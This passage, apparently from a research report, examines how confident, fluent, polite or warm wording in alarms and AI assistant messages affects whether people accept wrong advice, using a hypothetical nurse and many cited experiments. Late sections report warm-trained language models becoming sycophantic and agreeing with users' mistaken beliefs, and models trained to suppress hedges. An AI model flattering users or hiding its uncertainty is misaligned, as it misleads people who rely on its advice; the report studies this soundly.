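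Officers already had a procedure for stating confidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that they used it that March, when a radar under test failed to distinguish a simulated target from a real one. On 6 June, NORAD also reported "no confidence" in the false displays. These statements were useful because the officers who made them could compare the displays with the sensors.

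### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Hawaii alert of 2018

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later said that the system had rated its information at the highest level of reliability. He nonetheless told his superiors that the alert was a false alarm.

Petrov said he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Staff who checked the satellite's images could not see a missile, and ground radars later found nothing. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds for the alarm.

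The system's history was only one of Petrov's reasons, and he might have decided differently if it had reported 500 missiles. His experience is better evidence against trusting an unchecked confidence rating. The rating came from the same system that had mistaken sunlight for a launch, so it could not independently confirm the warning.

A second sensor doesn't always help either. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that it looked like the start of an American attack and that President Boris Yeltsin reported activating his mobile nuclear command system. Because the rocket was real, officers had to follow its path to learn that it wasn't heading for Russia.

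On 13 January 2018, during a drill, a state employee in Hawaii sent a live alert directly to the public's phones. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter immediately, and ended, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The message expressed no uncertainty, and residents had no earlier missile alerts to judge it by.

Officials contacted the U.S. military's Pacific Command within minutes and learned that it had detected no launch. Most residents couldn't make that call, and the correction didn't reach their phones for 38 minutes. Some people hid or said goodbye to their families. But the National Security Archive's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert* quotes an onlooker who saw most people in town carry on getting coffee or malasadas (doughnuts). The alert they received was worded as certainly as the state could make it, and they hadn't learned to ignore such alerts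 from earlier false ones.

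## Whether confident, fluent wording makes people accept wrong advice

Operators can learn to discount an alarm that is often false, but this takes time and feedback. A language model words each message anew, so operators may also judge a message by how it sounds. If confident wording leads people to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have questioned, the wording itself does harm, regardless of how accurate past alarms were.

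Confident wording could lead people to accept wrong advice even if it were no more persuasive for false alarms than for true ones. Suppose a confident message makes Dana more likely to call the rapid response team without looking at the patient, and by the same amount whether the alarm is true or false. If 2% of the monitor's alarms are true, about 49 of every 50 extra calls would be for patients who were fine.

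Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from chat assistants and quizzes, not from alarms.

### Why confidence and easy reading might persuade

People often treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

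Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy usually serves people well with each other. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) notes that people are typically more confident when they are more likely to be correct. They show their confidence in what they say, their tone of voice and how quickly they answer. But a language model can produce the same signs of confidence whether or not it is likely to be right.

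People also seem to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. But this experiment varied how legible the words were, not how well they were written.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that confident wording and fluent wording both mislead people who use language models. Models often write this way by default, even when they are making things up, and users may mistake that style for reliability.

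Adding a hedge should make people more careful if they are persuaded by confidence. But if they are persuaded by how easily the advice reads, they could trust a long, fluent explanation even when it includes a hedge.

### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested both hedges and length. Each of their 301 participants read a language model's answers and explanations for forty questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

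The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter over the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true".

They then calculated how far each set of confidence ratings was from the model's real accuracy. The measure, called expected calibration error, sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence ratings:

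calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a participant rates 60 answers as about 90% likely to be correct and 40 answers as about 50% likely. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second are correct, the ratings are off by an average of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The calibration gap is the difference between this error for people and for the model. If the model's error were 8 points, the gap would be 12 points.

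A person can be well calibrated on average and still have no idea which answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, using a figure called the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence rating

Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's. It measures how much of the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones does not reach the reader.

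| AUC | Model's internal confidence | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

With the models' usual explanations, people did only slightly better than guessing. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated how accurate the answers were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of them right. The same people might have been less overconfident with an easier set.

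In a second round of experiments, the researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also varied the length of the responses. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated confidence.

People's confidence rose with each step in the wording from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation. The effect of length is the closest these experiments come to a test of fluency, but longer explanations also give more reasons, and it is sensible to give reasons some weight. Here, though, people who read the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the briefest version).

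A longer message about bed 12 might similarly make Dana more likely to believe the alarm. The assistant could add three sentences on how falling oxygen can precede a collapse, but they would be true whether the patient was dying or the sensor had come loose.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

In the second round, the wording was unrelated to how likely an answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues next estimated what would happen if the two were linked. They set two cut-offs for the model's internal confidence. Answers below the lower one should say "not sure", answers above the higher one "sure", and the rest "somewhat sure". They then kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the wording this rule would have chosen.

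In the remaining ratings, the calibration gap was much narrower for all three models, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though their calibration was generally still worse than the models'. The result is a simulation, because no participant had used an assistant that followed the rule. People who used such an assistant every day might learn to trust its hedges more than these participants did.

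Matched wording did not help people answer the questions themselves. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to find a better one. The multiple-choice participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions, and the model was right on 39%.

An operator can often check a warning directly instead of relying on memory. Dana, for example, can go and see whether the patient in bed 12 is deteriorating. A hedge could therefore still be useful to her even if it only signalled that the message might be wrong.

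### "I'm not sure, but..."

In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) tested whether hedges change what people do as well as what they believe. They asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that expressed no doubt, hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), or hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

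People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often than people who saw no hedges. They also gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers added the hedges at random to right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong. The hedges may have helped by making people check, since the answers came with links to sources. If so, hedging an assistant's warnings could help even without identifying the doubtful ones, as long as the operator had a quick way to check. But a hedge would probably lose its effect if it appeared on every message, as an urgent tone might if a hospital used it for every alarm.

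Kim and colleagues' result is the clearest sign that wording alone can cause harm. The groups that saw AI answers differed only in whether those answers included a few extra words, which gave no information about which answers were right. People accepted more mistakes when the words were left out.

Kim and colleagues cite research on human speakers by Oba and Berger, who found that hedges were more persuasive in the first person ("I feel like...") than in an impersonal form ("It feels like..."). With the search engine, however, the first-person hedge was the one that put people off. The difference may lie in what the hedges meant, since "I feel like" offers an opinion and "I'm not sure" admits a doubt. Kim and colleagues also describe a study in which people's acceptance of advice from a program called "ShapeBot" depended on whether it claimed to think something or to know it. Designers therefore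 can't assume that all hedges have the same effect.

### Plain statements sound confident

Most of an assistant's sentences contain neither a hedge nor a claim of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people interpret these plain statements and how often language models produce them.

Researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, using 49 different instructions. Only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt when the researchers just asked the question, compared with about 65% when they asked the models to say how sure they were. The models then expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

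The researchers traced this reluctance to the way developers train chat models. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. One publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. The people whose choices trained it also preferred hedged answers less often. A chat model trained on such preferences may therefore learn to leave out doubts that an operator would need to know about.

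Zhou and colleagues then asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", and decided whether to accept the answer or look it up later. They accepted nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and nearly 90% of the plain statements, but only about 10% of the hedged replies.

The experiment exaggerates the effect of wording, because participants couldn't see the answer and had nothing else to go on. But a nurse reading a message about a patient in another room is in much the same position until she checks on the patient. Dana's message said that the monitor had "picked up early deterioration". That wording didn't express certainty, but she would probably read it as certain.

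Telling a model to avoid phrases such as "I'm certain" may therefore achieve little if it makes plain statements instead of hedging, which is what made people careful in this experiment.

### When early confidence is misplaced

Zhou and colleagues also tested what people learn from an assistant over time. Three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback after each one. They gained a point for accepting a right answer, lost one for accepting a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking up the answer.

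When the AI always expressed certainty about right answers and hedged wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers expressed with certainty in the first twenty rounds. They averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the last thirty, when the AI's confidence again matched whether it was right. The last group saw five right answers that were hedged. They did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

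So misplaced confidence did more lasting damage than misplaced doubt. Participants who had seen misplaced confidence also accepted hedged answers more often than the accurate group (9% compared with 3%), although every hedged answer was wrong. They seem to have stopped taking the assistant's wording seriously in general.

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI. Although they saw inflated percentages, they judged its answers well by the end of fifty trials. That AI was overconfident throughout, whereas the one in Zhou and colleagues' experiment changed after twenty rounds, so what people had correctly learned about it became wrong. A hospital's assistant could change in the same way whenever its supplier updated the model. The size of the lasting damage is uncertain, though, because each group had only 25 people.

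### Confidence that people supply themselves

An assistant may also seem confident simply because it is a machine. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, people watched another participant or an artificial agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint pattern, then rated how confident the chooser seemed, from 0 to 100. The human and the machine were equally accurate and fast, and neither reported its confidence.

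| Experiment | People watching | Perceived confidence of the human | Perceived confidence of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, "robot" with human-like behaviour | 113 | 46 | 54 |
| Patterns, "robot" with faster, more uniform responses | 109 | 52 | 64 |
| Patterns, "computer algorithm" | 56 | 48 | 57 |
| Which country has more people | 59 | 59 | 63 |

When the task was to name the emotion on a face, people no longer saw the machine as more confident overall. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see machines as confident at tasks they expect machines to do well. To test this, they first showed people one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time, then made the two equally accurate. People still rated the formerly better one as slightly more confident (59 against 55).

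People also thought that both humans and machines were more confident when they chose quickly. A person who answers at once usually finds the question easy, but a program may answer a hard question just as fast. An assistant could therefore seem confident just because it explains an alarm within a second.

In another experiment, 52 people made a choice and could change it after seeing advice. They switched about 30% of the time when the advice disagreed with them, and the odds of switching were roughly four times as high when the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. This experiment didn't ask how confident the adviser seemed, so people may have switched because they thought algorithms were more accurate. The difference in perceived confidence also shrank as people watched the machine make mistakes, which fits the view that operators learn from a system's record.

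People's self-confidence also matters. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events, during which they could ask an AI for advice. People asked more often when they had more confidence in the AI and less in their own abilities. A new nurse on her first night shift might rely on an assistant more than Dana would, even if it used the same words.

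These experiments suggest that removing confident phrases won't remove the impression of confidence. If people assume that an AI assistant is sure, the assistant may have to express doubt more clearly than a colleague would.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People can also accept a wrong answer merely because it is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always say that they didn't know.

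The researchers chose details that few people would have written about online, and a model called Step 3.5 Flash got them wrong almost every time. The newer models they tried often answered most of the questions correctly, but all failed on the hardest one. Because Step 3.5 Flash was nearly always wrong, accepting its advice couldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI. The other three experiments also varied whether people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. The table gives the range across these three, except for confidence, which only one measured.

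| | No AI | AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 17–35% | 1–2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 21–41% | 2–8% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 27–28% | 7–11% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27–33% | 14–17% |
| Confidence out of 100, no money at stake | 30 | 76 |
| Confidence out of 100, money at stake | 38 | 74 |

Without money at stake, people with AI advice gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it, so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. They were also about two and a half times as confident. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an assistant's message would on a nurse's phone, and the result was similar.

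Money made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another) and got more answers right when AI was available. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

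These incentives were tiny compared with a patient's life, and a nurse has much stronger reasons to be careful, but also stronger reasons to act. Declining to answer in the film quiz carried no penalty, whereas a nurse who does nothing about a true alarm may lose a patient.

The experiments varied whether people could get advice, but not how it was worded. No participant saw the same wrong answer with a hedge, so the results can't show how much of the harm came from the AI's wording. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough. They also accept that people may simply have trusted the AI, or felt that answering took less effort once they had an answer in front of them. If either of these explains the result, a less fluent or more hesitant message might have done nearly as much harm.

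A convincing adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, or not discuss it at all, before deciding. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but donations did not differ between the groups.

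This is a useful warning against treating trust ratings as decisions. But people usually know what they value before they discuss a donation, and there is no correct amount to give. People judging a chatbot's claim about a cartoon turtle had much less to weigh it against. A nurse who hasn't been near bed 12 all night depends more on the message than one who has just left it and has her own evidence.

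### Time pressure and training

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering questions they knew little about, without time pressure. Operators know their work, but they often have only seconds to decide and other tasks waiting.

Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives removed the effect. When the pathologists described earlier followed wrong advice, they made larger errors under time pressure.

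Training should help people notice when a confident message is wrong. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study rarely improved on the model because they lacked specialist knowledge, and the people who accepted wrong answers about films probably lacked it too. But the pathologists seldom gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one.

But professionals sometimes accept fluent mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model made up. They argue that skilled people may accept plausible errors when they have too little time to check or don't know where a system tends to fail. Both conditions are common on a night shift.

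The physicians described earlier usually resisted a language model's wrong advice unless they thought a cited source supported it. This finding concerns citations rather than tone, and neither that study nor the one with pathologists varied how confident the AI sounded while keeping its advice the same. Still, a confident explanation, like a citation, could make a false alarm seem well founded to a nurse.

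## Whether a polite, warm or upbeat manner lowers people's guard

People tend to be less suspicious of someone who is pleasant to them, so the "Hi Dana!" at the start of the message about bed 12 might make Dana less likely to question a false alarm. A rude message could also do harm if it annoyed her enough that she stopped paying attention to the assistant.

Experiments on this question conflict. In some, a pleasant manner led people to accept wrong advice, while in others it made them more careful or a rude manner improved their work. The results differ partly because researchers have used words such as "polite", "friendly" and "warm" for quite different things.

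Politeness softens a demand or shows respect, as in "Sorry to interrupt, but could you please check bed 12?" Friendliness treats the listener as someone familiar ("Hi Dana!"), empathy shows concern for how the listener feels ("I know it's been a long night"), and cheerfulness expresses good spirits ("Just one little alarm for you!"). A speaker can be polite without being friendly, or cheerful without being empathetic.

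### Manners as good timing

Research on machine manners began with equipment that had no personality. In a chapter on human-machine etiquette, Miller argues that people apply the social rules they learned from each other to any complex machine that behaves somewhat unpredictably. He defines etiquette as the roles and behaviour that people expect of each other in a given setting. Politeness, one part of etiquette, protects what he calls "face", a person's wish to have their will and interests treated as important.

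A machine can be polite without saying "please". Miller worked on an assistant for helicopter pilots that at first offered far more help than they needed. Human pilots spent nearly a third of their time telling each other what they intended to do, so the designers added a simple display that showed what the assistant planned to do and let pilots give it instructions. Pilots then accepted the assistant more readily, and the crew and assistant together seem to have performed better.

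Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, compared well-mannered and bad-mannered versions of an automated adviser. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used the adviser to diagnose faults in simulated aircraft engines, and it was reliable 60% or 80% of the time. The well-mannered version waited for people to finish what they were doing, while the bad-mannered one repeatedly interrupted them and hurried them on to the next step.

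People did nearly as well with a well-mannered adviser that was 60% reliable as with a bad-mannered one that was 80% reliable, so good manners apparently made up for the lower reliability. People also trusted the two about equally, which is worrying if operators' trust is meant to match what a system can do.

Interruptions make a diagnosis harder whatever their wording, so the bad-mannered adviser probably made some of its good advice less useful by giving it at the wrong moment. The experiment gives designers a reason not to interrupt operators unnecessarily, but it provides very little evidence about tone, such as whether to greet an operator with "Hi Dana!"

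Waiting for a better moment also has a drawback. In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) tested a wearable system that managed soldiers' radio messages much as a good secretary would. It used sensors on the head and chest to estimate how busy a soldier was. When the soldier was overloaded, it sent low-priority messages to a handheld computer as text and played a louder tone before high-priority ones.

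Overloaded soldiers did better at their main task with this help, but were less aware of what was happening in their other tasks. If Dana were resuscitating a patient, a considerate assistant might hold back the message about the empty drip in bed 4, and she would probably be grateful. If it held back every minor alarm for an hour, she could leave the room unaware that three patients had been slowly getting worse. The sensors could also misjudge her workload. In the team's tests on people moving around, they classified workload correctly 70% to 95% of the time.

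### When a rude manner improved performance

de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009), in *Could you be a little nicer?*, varied the tone of voice instead of the timing. Fourteen people sent unmanned vehicles to rescue sites in a firefighting simulation. An automated assistant recommended where to send them in a friendly or a rude voice, and again its reliability was 60% or 80%.

In the preliminary results, people were more accurate with the rude voice. The experimenters also asked questions during the task to test how well people understood the situation. People did worst on these when the voice was friendly and the advice was only 60% reliable. We would expect this if friendliness lowered people's guard, because they most needed to keep track of the situation themselves when the advice was poor. These results come from only fourteen people, so they are tentative.

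*The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with usable data from 204 students. About half of them matched taxis to the nearest customers on a map. The others did the same task as a military scenario, matching friendly units to enemy ones. An automated aid listed the possible pairs, either in no particular order or ranked from best to worst, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time.

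Guyton kept the wording of the aid's advice the same for everyone and varied only the feedback after each choice. In the encouraging version, students read "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up" after a correct choice and "I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one" after a wrong one. In the other version, they read "correct answer" after a correct choice and might read "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare" after a wrong one.

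Guyton expected the encouraging feedback to help. In fact students did slightly better with the blaming version, although only in some conditions.

| | Encouraging feedback | Blaming feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, taxi story | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Correct choices, military story | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Correct choices, aid with ranked list | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Said they used the aid, ranked list (10–100) | 53 | 60 |
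| Confident they could manage without the aid (10–100) | 67 | 63 |

The last two rows suggest an explanation. Students who kept reading that they were wrong had a little less confidence in themselves and said they used the aid more. The aid was right more often than not, so using it more improved their results. Guyton, Pak and Rovira later published the study. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality*, their summary on catlab, says that bad manners can increase automation bias. The increased bias improved performance when the aid ranked the options and was 80% reliable. Using the aid more would presumably have hurt the students' results if it had usually been wrong.

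A rude manner can also lower people's guard. Dana might check an alarm less carefully if the assistant's last three messages had made her feel incompetent.

The two versions differed in more than manner, though. The blaming messages appeared in red when a student made a mistake, and the color may have drawn students' attention. The encouraging messages were often longer, which could have made the result slower to read. The analysis also seems to count each student's four blocks of trials as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Accuracy did not differ between the versions in the military story, which students rated as the more critical task, so it is hard to predict what would happen on a ward.

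### A polite chatbot with wrong answers

Attempts to repeat the early finding that good manners raise trust had produced mixed results before Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin ran their own experiment with a chatbot. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, they list several of these attempts, including Spain and Madhavan's *The role of automation etiquette and pedigree in automation trust and dependence* (2009). In their own experiment, Pak and colleagues directly measured how often people accepted wrong answers.

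The 196 participants, all university students or military cadets, took a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Seventy-six had no help, 68 had a chatbot with a neutral manner, and 52 had a polite one. The chatbot was a simulation that displayed prepared answers one word at a time. It answered 21 questions correctly and gave plausible false answers to the other nine, each matching one of the quiz's choices.

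The paper reports that people chose the chatbot's false answer at a rate of .25 with the neutral version and .20 with the polite one. It would be natural to read this as a quarter and a fifth of the false answers, but the quiz scores rule that out. The paper gives .62 as the matching rate for correct answers from the polite chatbot. If people had accepted 62% of its correct answers and 20% of its false ones, their highest possible average score would have been

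0.62 × 21 + 0.80 × 9 ≈ 20.2 out of 30, or 67%

They actually averaged 69%. The figures make sense if they are shares of all thirty questions, so .20 means six questions. The first two rows of the table use this reading.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 19.2 of 21 (91%) | 18.6 of 21 (89%) |
| False answers accepted | 7.5 of 9 (83%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
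| Average quiz score | 68% | 69% |
| Trust in the chatbot (10-step scale) | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Mental demand | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Pak and colleagues call the effect of politeness modest. On this reading it was larger, because people with the polite chatbot rejected twice as many false answers (three instead of one and a half) while accepting nearly as many correct ones. But they still accepted two thirds of the false answers. Most of them had little chance of spotting the mistakes, since people without a chatbot got only 39% of the questions right.

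Politeness changed what people did, but the difference in their trust in the chatbot was not statistically significant. A hospital that surveyed its nurses on how much they trusted an assistant could miss an effect like this. The cadets trusted the chatbot less than the university students did, but politeness had a similar effect on both groups.

Pak and colleagues think politeness made people more careful by drawing more attention to the answers, which would fit the higher ratings for mental demand. They also accept that people may have looked more closely because they didn't expect a chatbot to be polite.

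A simpler explanation is that some of the polite answers read strangely. The researchers made them by asking a chatbot to add two "politeness markers" to each neutral answer and make it sound more like an encyclopedia. In one published example, a false answer about who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, credits an invented Italian immigrant named Giancarlo Fabbroni. The polite version has "With respect" in the middle of his life story for no obvious reason and ends with the claim that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry".

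That ending strongly hints that the story may be false. The polite version of the correct answer, which names the architect Julia Morgan, has no such hint. An earlier draft ended with an offer to "politely inquire further", but the phrase disappeared when the researchers asked for a shorter version. When they asked the chatbot what politeness markers were, its list included hedging and remarks such as "I'm not sure if I'm asking this correctly". Some of the effect could therefore have come from hints of doubt, which have made people more careful in other experiments.

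This is one question out of thirty, and the other polite answers may have been better matched. Testing whether politeness caused the result would require a new set of answers with the same amount of doubt in both versions. The result also concerns stiff, formal politeness, such as opening with "With respect", rather than friendliness.

### Warm and chatty assistants

*Rel-A.I.* (2024), by some of the same researchers who ran the quiz on capital cities, was an early study of how greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" affect whether people accept a language model's answers. People accepted about 30% more answers from models they perceived as more competent. A greeting can evidently affect how capable an assistant seems as well as how friendly, so it is hard to attribute a change in people's behaviour to warmth alone.

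*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports the most useful recent experiment, which measured whether people agreed with an assistant separately from whether they checked its answers. The experiment gave 199 people six factual questions and randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot. Everyone saw three correct and three incorrect answers. They could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

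When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than the neutral one. But whether they checked its answers depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some people checked everything and others checked nothing, regardless of how the chatbot behaved.

If this holds for operators, Dana's habits would largely determine whether she walked to bed 12. The friendly greeting would matter most when she didn't go, and might also matter when she had looked and still wasn't sure. A hospital that wanted staff to check more would then do better to work on training and staffing than to remove greetings.

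There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants earned only ten pence per question and had nothing else at stake. The questions were also tricky. One asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus of insects, not an individual animal. Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. A nurse at the bedside usually has better evidence to check against.

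A conversational style can make false health advice more believable. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant replied in either a more conversational or a less conversational style, and people found the more conversational version more credible.

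Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking the answer, and clicking it was either optional or required before they could go on. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. Some of them may already have had doubts, but the result suggests that a small written warning may not be enough to offset the effect of a chatty assistant in a hospital.

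The experiment measured how credible people found the advice, and nobody had to act on it. A claim can also become more believable and still fail to convince most people. Being conversational is not quite the same as being friendly. Sundar thinks the conversational style persuades because the answer seems tailored to the person's own question. By that reasoning, a message that mentioned Dana's patient and her last visit to him could be persuasive without a greeting.

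### Who responds to tone, and in which role

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, compared tones of AI explanation in three kinds of task. People rated how much they wanted to watch a film, how far they agreed with one side of a public controversy, or how likely a defendant was to reoffend. They answered first without explanations, then with neutral ones, and finally with explanations in another tone, such as formal, authoritative, casual or humorous.

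Tone affected people's opinions on controversial topics regardless of their age, gender or personality. For films and predictions about reoffending, its effect varied from person to person, and older people were more open to influence. Because everyone saw the neutral explanations first, practice or tiredness may explain some of the changes.

The reoffending task is the closest of the three to a warning, since the AI gave a risk score and the reasons for it. If tone also affects different operators in different ways, a hospital might find no average effect among its nurses even though a casual manner made some more trusting and others less. Okoso and colleagues also found that very extroverted people's impressions of a tone did not match their decisions.

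Empathy alone has made less difference in the one medical setting that Okoso and colleagues describe, home healthcare triage (deciding how urgently a patient at home needs care). Gómez and colleagues found that giving the AI a rational or an empathetic character had no significant effect in that setting.

Politeness may also affect how people respond to a robot after it makes a mistake. In *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots*, people were more willing to deal with a polite robot again than a casual one, even when it had slightly failed at its task. They also thought the polite robot had contributed more. The effect was smaller when the robot acted as an expert than when it provided a service.

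This might mean that operators would forgive a polite assistant's false alarms for longer, which could slow the cry-wolf effect. That would be useful if the alarms were worth answering. But people who forgive a robot for one small failure may not forgive an assistant that raises forty false alarms a week because of loose sensors.

### When warmth changes the facts

All of these researchers tried to change the manner of the advice without changing its content. A language model generates both together, so making it warmer can also change what it tells people.

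In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic answers, then compared them with the original versions on tasks where mistakes could do harm. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They gave more incorrect facts and worse medical advice, and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

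The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard capability tests hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at those scores would not have noticed the problem. The researchers also trained some models to sound colder, and those models did not lose accuracy in the same way. This suggests that the warmth caused the errors, rather than the extra training itself.

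Suppose Dana replies to the message about bed 12, "I'm exhausted, and it's probably just his sensor again." A model trained to be kind might agree that it's probably the sensor, falsely reassuring her about a true alarm. An experiment with prepared answers would not detect that risk.

The risk is probably smaller when the assistant only passes on an alarm, because it is given the monitor's reading and doesn't have to recall any facts. The risk grows when the assistant explains the alarm or discusses it with a tired nurse. A hospital is also more likely to put "be friendly" in the assistant's instructions than to retrain the model, and an instruction may have a weaker effect than training. Newer models may also be less affected. But a hospital can't assume that changing the assistant's manner won't affect its accuracy, and would need to test its accuracy again after the change.

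### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less once we consider what they compared a pleasant manner with. De Visser and colleagues compared a friendly voice with a rude one, and Guyton compared encouragement with blame. Neither included a neutral manner. Quite possibly, blame and warmth both make people accept more advice than a neutral manner would, blame by making them doubt themselves and warmth by making them like the assistant. In that case, the results of Guyton and of Yazan and colleagues would both be right.

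Pak and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues both included a neutral chatbot for comparison, but their experiments had opposite results. People accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that was formal, slightly odd and sometimes hinted at doubt, and more from one that was warm. This difference in manner is the likeliest reason the results differed, so we shouldn't conclude from the first chatbot that a friendly greeting would make a nurse more careful.

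The share of advice that was right also affects whether a more persuasive manner looks helpful. Suppose a manner leads people to accept 10 more pieces of advice in every 100, whether or not the advice is right. If a share r of the advice is right, and people have only two options to choose from, then

change in correct decisions per 100 = 10 × r − 10 × (1 − r) = 10 × (2r − 1)

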